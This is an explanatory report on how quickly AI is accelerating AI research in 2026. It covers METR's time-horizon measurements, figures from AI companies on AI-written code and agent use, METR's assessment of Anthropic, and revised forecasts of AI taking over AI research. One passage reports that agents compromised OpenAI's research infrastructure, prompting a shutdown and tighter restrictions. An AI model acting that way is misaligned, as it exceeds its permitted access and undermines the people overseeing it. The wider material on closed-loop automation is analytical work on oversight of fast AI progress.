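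It is also unclear what the agents lack. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the failures came from too little creativity, poor judgement or a tendency to lock on to an early conclusion. How long the weakness will last depends partly on the answer. Better instructions or new training exercises might soon teach an agent to use its whole budget, but nobody has a comparable plan for teaching it to find a good question.

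### Does AI progress need much of this judgement?

Anthropic doubts that weak research taste prevents AI systems from advancing AI research alone, because ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart and Claude is already good at the incremental work in between. Anthropic also suggests that models may learn research taste, just as they learned to explain why a joke is funny after failing at it for a while.

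The historical evidence is mixed on whether progress comes from small changes or large ones. The compute needed to match AlexNet fell mostly through many small changes. But two large changes, the move to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, accounted for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. Incremental research also needs judgement. SDPO is a modest advance compared with the Transformer, yet Epoch AI's agents couldn't match it even when they knew about it.

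The disagreement depends on how AI companies spend their time. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the development of leading models depends on open-ended research and how much on raising known scores. If nearly all of it depends on raising known scores, their agents' failures would slow a company down only a little, and people could supply the missing judgement. The failures would matter much more in a closed loop, where nobody would notice that an agent had given up on a good idea after five hours.

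### What time horizons can no longer measure

METR's time horizon puts a great many such tasks on a single scale. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve of roughly this form:

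P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If b is 1, the agent succeeds on 20% of tasks four times as long as h, and on 80% of tasks a quarter as long.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete. A horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

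The table's figures for the first five models come from *Automating AI Research* (2026), in Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. GPT-6 Astra's result comes from METR's November update.

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 6 hours |
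| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a work week |

Similar multiples in the table can represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. The tenfold rise from GPT-4 to o1 therefore took a smaller improvement than the ninefold rise from o1 to GPT-5.2.

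By early 2026, the tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models well. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. METR had added longer ones, but Claude Opus 4.6 soon did well on most of those too. At the time of Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), the estimate for that model was 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Long tasks are expensive to calibrate because doing so means paying an expert for days or weeks, and METR has often had to estimate how long the tasks would take.

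The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed it in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. A horizon estimated at 40 hours could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

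METR responded on 20 November 2026 with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays that time horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months.

The new tasks also included work that computers can't grade. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A model's measured time horizon can therefore double several times without the model getting any better at deciding what is worth testing.

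METR's chart may also overstate what AI can do in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared it with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from the chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is expected, because the extrapolations are not METR's own measurements and the companies' tasks are messier than METR's. METR had already found that agents do worse on messy tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. METR's human completion times also come from people new to each project. A company's own staff know the code and would finish the same work sooner, so horizons based on their times would be shorter.

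## What do AI companies report about their own pace?

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published figures on how much of their own work AI was doing. The figures were large and rising quickly, but they mostly measured activity, such as lines of code and hours of agent use. The companies said much less about the overall speed of their research, and their claims about it were far more modest.

### Code

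In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative, because its records miss some of Claude's lines and some of the remaining code wasn't written by hand. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

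The amount of code also grew. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. (Elsewhere in the same essay the baseline is 2021–2025, but output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024.)

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, which engineers then approved. The share had been 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). By October, Pichai thought the measure was no longer relevant, and Google was tracking productivity and quality instead, according to Fraga's *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (2026).

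Pichai had good reason to drop this measure. The share of code written by AI can't go above 100%, and it doesn't show how much faster anyone works. In an October 2025 discussion on its blog, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

Counting lines has the same problem, and Anthropic says that its eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that wouldn't have happened without AI. The fixes were useful but not worth four years of an engineer's time, or somebody would have done them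 already.

### How much of the work agents do

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives a more direct measure. Anthropic rates its research and development tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" at the level just below full autonomy, where it does most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervise. Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Over 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or higher, but none of it was fully autonomous.

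Anthropic based the index on about 15,000 tasks. It drew them from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, then sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the rating. Relying on Claude for the ratings is a weakness, because Epoch AI has found that models tend to prefer their own output to better human work. Even if every rating were right, the index would only measure how much work staff delegate. A team could hand a quarter of its tasks to Claude and still finish no sooner, because it was waiting for chips or a manager's decision.

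OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also from September, gives more detail on agent use. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day a person worked. Before June, their total running time had been less than the staff's working time. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since records began in January 2025. OpenAI also announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

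Eight hours of an agent's time can be worth much more or much less than a person's day, depending on whether the agent succeeds. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. Still, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

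OpenAI acknowledges that these measures have limits. Its supply of compute has grown significantly since 2025, so agents don't account for all of the extra experiments. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck, and overall progress to lag behind the figures for code and experiments. It also counts managers and people who build infrastructure as researchers.

Events that summer showed that researchers can stay busy while work on the best models slows. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Experiments per person still reached a record in August. When OpenAI placed further restrictions on its Astra model on 7 August, the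 chips assigned to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week, but about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models.

Google has disclosed less about its researchers' use of AI. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reports that some components of AI research are being automated but people remain involved, and that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration". The 75% code share covers all of Google's new code, so it can't be compared directly with a finding about AI research. Even so, a company can evidently automate most of its programming without seeing a significant speedup in research as a whole.

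### Asking the staff

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which excludes extras like the 800 fixes. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases.

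People can be badly wrong about their own speed. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took about 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had cut their working time by about 20%.

That result applies to the tools of early 2025. METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, suggested that AI's effect on developers' speed had changed. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, although neither estimate clearly differed from zero. METR thought the real gains were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI, and AI probably helps most with those tasks.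 Fair trials of this kind get harder to run as developers come to depend on AI.

So we can't work out from the trials how far off Anthropic's staff were, but the trials are a good reason to distrust a median of four. METR (2026) noted in May that surveys have tended to show larger gains than field experiments, though it is hard to say how much they overestimate. METR still finds surveys useful because they are cheap and can cover questions that experiments can't. But the surveys need to be good, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised Anthropic's February 2026 judgement about the risks of automated research for relying mainly on weak evidence, the answers of 16 employees.

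The comparison in the question is also getting harder to imagine. By May 2026, one Anthropic employee hadn't personally written any code for about five months. Someone in that position has to guess how quickly they would now write code themselves.

### What eight times the code implies

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out labour uplift from the code figures instead. Labour uplift is how many times more research work people get done with AI than without it. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding and the other half on everything else, such as planning experiments and interpreting results, and that AI only helps with the coding. Suppose also that a new line of code is as useful as an old one. In the simplest version of the model, research output is then:

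research output = √(code × other work)

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by √8, or about 2.8 times.

This version assumes that the elasticity of substitution, σ, between code and other work is 1. Kwa found that the answer hardly changes for other plausible values, because researchers would also change how they spend their time. His model gives these results for an eightfold rise in code:

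| σ | Speedup in coding itself | Time spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

In the top row, code is a poor substitute for other work, so researchers use the time they save to think and plan. They spend so few hours coding that they would produce eight times as much code only if AI made coding extremely fast. In the bottom row, code can replace much of the other work, so researchers code for most of the day and need a smaller speedup to produce the same amount.

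If code couldn't replace other work at all, research could at most double, because even instant coding would free only the half of the day that researchers used to spend on it. They could also use at most twice as much code, so if they produced eight times as much, most of the new code wouldn't contribute to research.

Kwa concluded that the uplift at Anthropic was probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. Some of his colleagues at METR disagreed, mainly because they doubted the new lines were as useful as the old ones. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Claude's code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, the eightfold rise in lines shrinks to 4.4-fold and the uplift falls to 2.1. Nate Rush suggested that the code might be 1.5 times as long as needed and that half of it might have very little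 value. That would leave 2.7 times as much useful code and an uplift of 1.6.

Wordiness probably can't explain most of the increase, though, because AI was already writing most of the code at Anthropic at the end of 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level. By mid-2026 it was 8 times the old level. Low-value code is harder to rule out, since people are more tempted to write it when it takes less effort. Kwa's estimate could also be too low, because he assumed that AI helped only with code.

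### From faster researchers to faster progress

Research speeds up less than researchers' productivity does, because they still have to share the same chips. In a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, labour has a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45, so Kwa's uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast (2.8^0.55), and Rush's 1.6 makes it about 1.3 times as fast. If algorithms account for half of normal AI progress, as AI 2027 assumes, the same eightfold rise in code would raise the overall pace by about 40% using Kwa's figure and 15% using Rush's.

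In April 2026, Anthropic judged that AI was "well short" of doubling the company's overall rate of progress. Its August risk report described research as significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

These statements are harder to reconcile with the staff survey. By the same formula, a fourfold productivity uplift would make research about 2.1 times as fast. Anthropic avoided the conflict by estimating that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the observed uplift. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes both the fourfold figure and this conversion, and guesses that an uplift of about 5 would be enough to double progress. The AI Futures Project's model implies that it would take an uplift of about 8.

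If the observed uplift was 4x, Anthropic's estimate would mean that output has to rise 40-fold to double the pace of progress. Assuming a steady relationship, doubling everyone's output would then speed up progress by only about 14%, compared with about 35% using Redwood's figure. Anthropic's number looks too pessimistic unless a shortage of chips constrains its research much more than the usual models assume. Anthropic had not published its method when Kwa examined the claim.

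### Reasons to exaggerate and to understate

All three companies sell the kind of AI that these figures make look useful. If Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code when they use Claude, other companies have a reason to buy Claude, and investors have a reason to think Anthropic will stay ahead.

Safety commitments give the companies the opposite incentive. They have promised extra precautions once AI speeds up research beyond certain thresholds, so a low estimate can spare them expense and delay. In August, Anthropic estimated its speedup at less than twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Companies also have secrets to protect. When METR assessed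 Anthropic's acceleration, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

The published figures fit both incentives. Anthropic's eightfold rise in code appeared in a public essay and Google's 75% figure in a statement by its chief executive, while the cautious estimates of overall speed appeared in the companies' safety reports. Measures of code differ from measures of research speed, so all of these figures could be accurate. Anthropic also used its essay to argue that the world should have the option of slowing AI development, so the large figures are not purely advertising.

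OpenAI thinks companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and monitor figures like these.

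## What did outside evaluators find at Anthropic?

METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI, two questions that the company's published figures had left open. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

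### Eleven weeks inside the company

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse the data. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes a longer list of the internal data, which also includes measurements from different stages of training, Anthropic's own analyses of its speedup and its forecasts for a future model.

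*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's scores for them. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions.

Anthropic also had the right to remove any non-public information from the published text. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether a finding depended on the removed information. METR could also publish its broadest conclusions. But because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, readers can check little of the case beyond the trend in benchmark scores. The full evidence might not have been conclusive either, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

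### How benchmarks become a single slope

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark can't track models for long, because early models fail nearly all of its questions and later ones answer nearly all of them. An index of this kind joins many benchmarks together by giving each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D. It assumes that a model's score follows a curve:

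score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here a sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A computer fits C, D and a to all the known scores. Suppose a is 0.1 and a benchmark has a difficulty of 150. Models with abilities of 140, 150 and 160 would then score 27%, 50% and 73%. On an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 110, all three would score at least 95%, so it would hardly distinguish them. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link the tests they did take.

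To look for a change of pace, an analyst plots each model's ability against its date and fits a line that can bend once:

ability = s + b·t + c·max(0, t − T)

In this formula, t is time, s is the starting level and T is the date of the bend, here October 2025. The slope is b before the bend and b + c after it, so the acceleration is (b + c)/b. METR dated models by when they became available to most Anthropic employees, which let it place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

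The slope since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart and shows a recent trend of about 29 points a year, so the earlier trend must have been about 15. At the new rate, Anthropic makes roughly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of analysing the data. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The date chosen for the bend can change the estimate a lot when there are few models after it. In April 2026, Anthropic's own estimate of the change was 1.86 times with the bend at the release of Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times with the bend at Opus 4.6.

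### A bend or a jump?

Including the unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz thinks these models rule out the possibility that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos Preview appeared, and then continued at the old rate. He considers that a valid reading of the public scores alone, since Mythos models are larger than Anthropic's previous best, the Opus models, and a one-off increase in size needn't mean that research has become faster.

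A jump and a bend could both have happened. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the chart well. If the bend comes ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for the model to affect research, the ratio is 1.69. dprkay suspects that the pace was nearer 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. This was an informal exercise on a published chart, and dprkay says the error bars are large enough for the whole pattern to be noise, but it shows how much of the 1.9 could come from treating a jump as part of a slope.

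The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the improvement since then look steeper than it was and put 1.4 closer to the truth. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would make 1.4 misleading. Every model in the index affects how difficult each benchmark appears, so if rivals' models do unusually well on benchmarks their makers trained for, those benchmarks look easier and Anthropic's gains on them count for less. The published evidence doesn't favour either explanation clearly enough to dismiss the 1.4.

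### How much of the acceleration did AI cause?

A steeper trend could have several causes. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR was confident in ruling out one of them, that Anthropic's training compute had started to grow faster. This was the most obvious alternative explanation, because larger training runs normally produce better models.

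METR then guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%. It called this judgement substantially uncertain, and thought other factors had probably influenced the acceleration when it began in late 2025. Anthropic redacted the reasons for the 80%. People inside the company also disagreed about the cause. According to dprkay, METR's report quotes eleven Anthropic researchers, two of whom mentioned hiring, and one of those two called it the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

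After the report came out, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of short notes begun that year. In Epoch AI's public index, the best models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that it had trained to reason by large-scale reinforcement learning. Each company's models sped up once, by about the same factor, but Anthropic's didn't do so until late 2025. Nobody had credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because agents weren't good enough in 2024. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

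This explains the size of the bend at least as well as AI assistance does, and it fits METR's view that something other than AI helped to start the acceleration. But a new training method should raise the slope once, after which the line should stay straight, whereas the line should keep getting steeper if AI is speeding up the research and each model is better at research than the last. One year of noisy scores isn't enough to tell which is happening, though METR also had internal data that bear on the question.

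METR's finding is about training compute, so it doesn't answer Tadepalli's objection about chips for experiments. If Anthropic added these chips in proportion to the labour uplift, weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute imply that labour supplied 55% of the speedup on a logarithmic scale. AI's direct help to researchers would then account for 44%, which is 55% of METR's 80%. One could still say that AI caused the chips' share too, since Anthropic wouldn't have bought the extra chips without it. But a regulatory limit on research compute would remove that share.

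*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) combines METR's two headline figures, a doubling of the pace of progress and an 80% share of that speedup due to AI, into an AI-caused pace of 1.7 times the historical rate. This led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecasts forward. If the causes of a speedup multiply, AI contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and everything else contributes 2^0.2, or about 1.15. Adding 80% of the extra pace to the original pace instead gives 1.8. The method matters less than the inputs. Keeping the 80% share but using METR's outer figures of 1.3 and 3 for the total gives an AI-caused pace of 1.2 or 2.4 times the historical rate. Keeping the doubling but lowering AI's share to 44% gives about 1.4.

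These figures refer to the overall pace. If algorithms normally provide half of progress, an overall pace of 1.7 corresponds to a progress multiplier of about 2.4 in AI 2027's terms.

### No bottleneck in sight

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR looked for bottlenecks, such as shortages of compute or data, and found no obvious one that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how close any of them might be.

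This is evidence against an imminent slowdown at Anthropic. It is weaker evidence about a software intelligence explosion, because Anthropic was still adding chips during the period METR studied.

METR also didn't find a closed loop. Its understanding was that AI couldn't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. But Anthropic's researchers told METR about "signs of life" that suggested this might soon change.

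### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

If AI is doubling the pace of the whole company, it must be making researchers much more than twice as productive. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) tries to estimate how much more. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version.

The calculation starts from effective compute. Since METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, better algorithms must account for the whole acceleration. To double total progress, algorithms must improve three times as fast if they normally supply half of it, or 2.5 times as fast if they normally supply two-thirds. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 times because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

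Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, and combines them as in the simplest version of the formula used earlier:

speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × compute for experiments)

If compute for experiments stays on its old trend, labour has to grow by a factor equal to the square of the desired speedup. Making algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times as fast therefore requires a labour uplift of 4 to 9. This range includes the uplifts of about 5 and 8 that Redwood Research and the AI Futures Project had thought necessary.

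The uplift also has to keep rising to maintain the faster pace, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Cotra suggests that after several months of accelerated progress, the uplift may need to be about 10. Suppose that algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, and that r is 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models. After six months of algorithmic progress at twice its old pace, the required uplift rises from 4 to about 7. After six months at three times the old pace, it rises from 9 to about 29. Cotra's figure of 10 is therefore plausible, but the range is very wide.

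Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to putting a researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. This differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, since ten people seldom get ten times as much done in an hour. Redwood Research similarly defines an uplift of 4 as AI being as useful as having every employee do four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings, without getting tired.

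The assumption that matters most is the one about compute for experiments. Changing it while keeping the rest of Cotra's argument gives these results for the initial uplift, before discoveries get harder:

| Compute for experiments | Uplift needed for algorithms to improve 2 times as fast | Uplift needed for 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Old trend, equal weight with labour (Cotra) | 4 | 9 |
| Old trend, labour has a weight of 0.55 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
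| Old trend, labour is a good substitute (σ = 2) | 3.3 | 6.1 |
| Old trend, labour is a poor substitute (σ = 0.5) | No uplift is enough | No uplift is enough |
| Rises with the labour uplift | 2 | 3 |

The uplift needed depends far more on whether Anthropic expanded its experiments along with its research labour, as Tadepalli expects, than on the exact weight of labour. If it did, an uplift of 2 to 3 would be enough to produce the acceleration, in line with the 2.5 that Kwa calculated from the amount of code in mid-2026. In the fourth row, by contrast, no amount of AI labour could have produced the acceleration on its own. Anthropic's figures for research compute would help more in estimating the labour uplift than another survey of its staff.

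Cotra supports the estimate of 10 with informal reports from Anthropic employees, who put their uplift from internal models at about 12. But both numbers could be too high. In its original review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's survey of 16 employees for its coarse answer options and the framing of its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The figure of 12 comes from informal reports, so it warrants at least as much caution as the survey results.

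The first step also assumes that twice as many index points mean twice the growth in effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch AI's index. If the same is true of AECI, the old rate of 15 points a year corresponds to about a tenfold yearly increase in effective compute, which matches the estimate from Genewein and colleagues. The new rate of 29 points corresponds to almost ninetyfold. If training compute still grows 3.75-fold a year, as in their figures, algorithms would have to become about 23 times as efficient each year, more than twice the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Anthropic's algorithms may have improved that quickly, but new kinds of training may instead have raised benchmark scores without an equal gain in efficiency. In that case, Cotra's calculation would start from too large a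 speedup.

### How far the result extends

METR warned that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Benchmarks consist largely of such tasks. Performance on messier work, such as designing AI evaluations, which models failed to do for Kinniment and colleagues, could be improving at the old rate. If progress in AI research depends on such work, a doubled slope on AECI overstates how much closer Anthropic has come to automating that research.

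Scores can also rise because developers train for the benchmarks. In its second explanation for the 1.4, METR supposes that Anthropic does less of this than its rivals, but such training would steepen the slope only if Anthropic began to do more of it after October 2025. Benchmark design could have the opposite effect. dprkay notes that people design new benchmarks in response to what current models can do, which might hide a real acceleration by making progress look like a straight line.

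The assessment covers only one company and about a year of accelerated progress. Anthropic overtook OpenAI during that year, so some of its faster progress may have come from catching up with methods OpenAI already had. nostalgebraist observes that the industry's best models did not speed up twice, in 2024 and again in 2025, to reach four times the original pace. A similar investigation at OpenAI or Google would help show whether Anthropic was ahead of a general trend or had an unusually good year.

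Outsiders also have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see. METR had no financial stake in the answer, and its broader data led it to about the same conclusion as the benchmarks. But its staff disagreed somewhat among themselves, and no second team has examined the same records.

The companion review of Anthropic's August risk report shows how much redactions can matter. The public version stated that AI had not yet made research twice as fast. The private version, as Brinsa describes it, gave a central estimate of just under twofold. Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, though it thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Cotra goes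 further and concludes from the November findings that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

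## How have forecasts changed since AI 2027?

After publishing AI 2027, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts considerably later, then moved them earlier in April, August and November 2026. METR's assessment of Anthropic led the team to forecast in November that AI would take over AI research in 2027, roughly the same time as in its original scenario.

### The first timing model and its critic

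The team chose 2027 before it had a model of the timing. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*) that 2027 was about Kokotajlo's median when they began writing in early 2024. Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, so companies mainly had to train it to do those. By the time the team had a timing model, moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. The model mostly served to explain the team's reasoning.

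In 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of this model, which forecast when AI would become a superhuman coder. One of the model's two methods extrapolated METR's time horizons, starting from 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while a second forecaster thought six weeks would be enough. Each gave about 40% probability to a curve with a constant doubling time and about 40% to one that grew faster than any exponential.

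Titotal objected most to the faster curve. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take no more than 50 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in just over four years. The required horizon hardly matters on such a curve. Going from 15 minutes to six weeks takes about 33 months, and going from six weeks to ten years takes only eight or nine more, compared with 32 if the doubling time stayed at five months.

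METR's data weren't enough to determine which curve was right. Titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves that both matched the data closely, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. Titotal also complained that the forecasters had done little to check the model against evidence, and that their write-up misdescribed parts of the code.

Lifland read the critique before it came out, agreed with some of it and promised several changes to the write-up, but still disagreed about the general method. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) later admitted in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that a graph they had shared also contained an error, and that its curve rose faster than a central run of the model. Lifland also came to think that the model's date for a superhuman coder, December 2028, was too early. His personal median had been 2030, because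 he expected the model to have flaws he hadn't found.

### A later date, and a score of 65%

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced the old model and put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old model had. Much of the change came from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The new forecast still depended heavily on the shape of the time-horizon curve. When a reader set horizons to grow only exponentially with effective compute, the model put full coding automation in 2042.

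The new milestone was the automated coder, an AI good enough at coding that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for its arrival was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo scored AI 2027's predictions for 2025 and found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would begin after 32 months, in December 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in compute and staff to slow, which moved their estimate to mid-2028.

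The individual scores varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. The best score on a version of SWE-bench reached 74.5% by mid-2025, against a forecast of 85%. The speedup from AI in research was much further behind, mostly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario. This speedup drives the scenario's intelligence explosion, so averaging it with revenue and chip purchases understated how far behind schedule the central mechanism was.

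By July, newer data had raised the score to about 75%, and in August the team gave a range of 70% to 90%.

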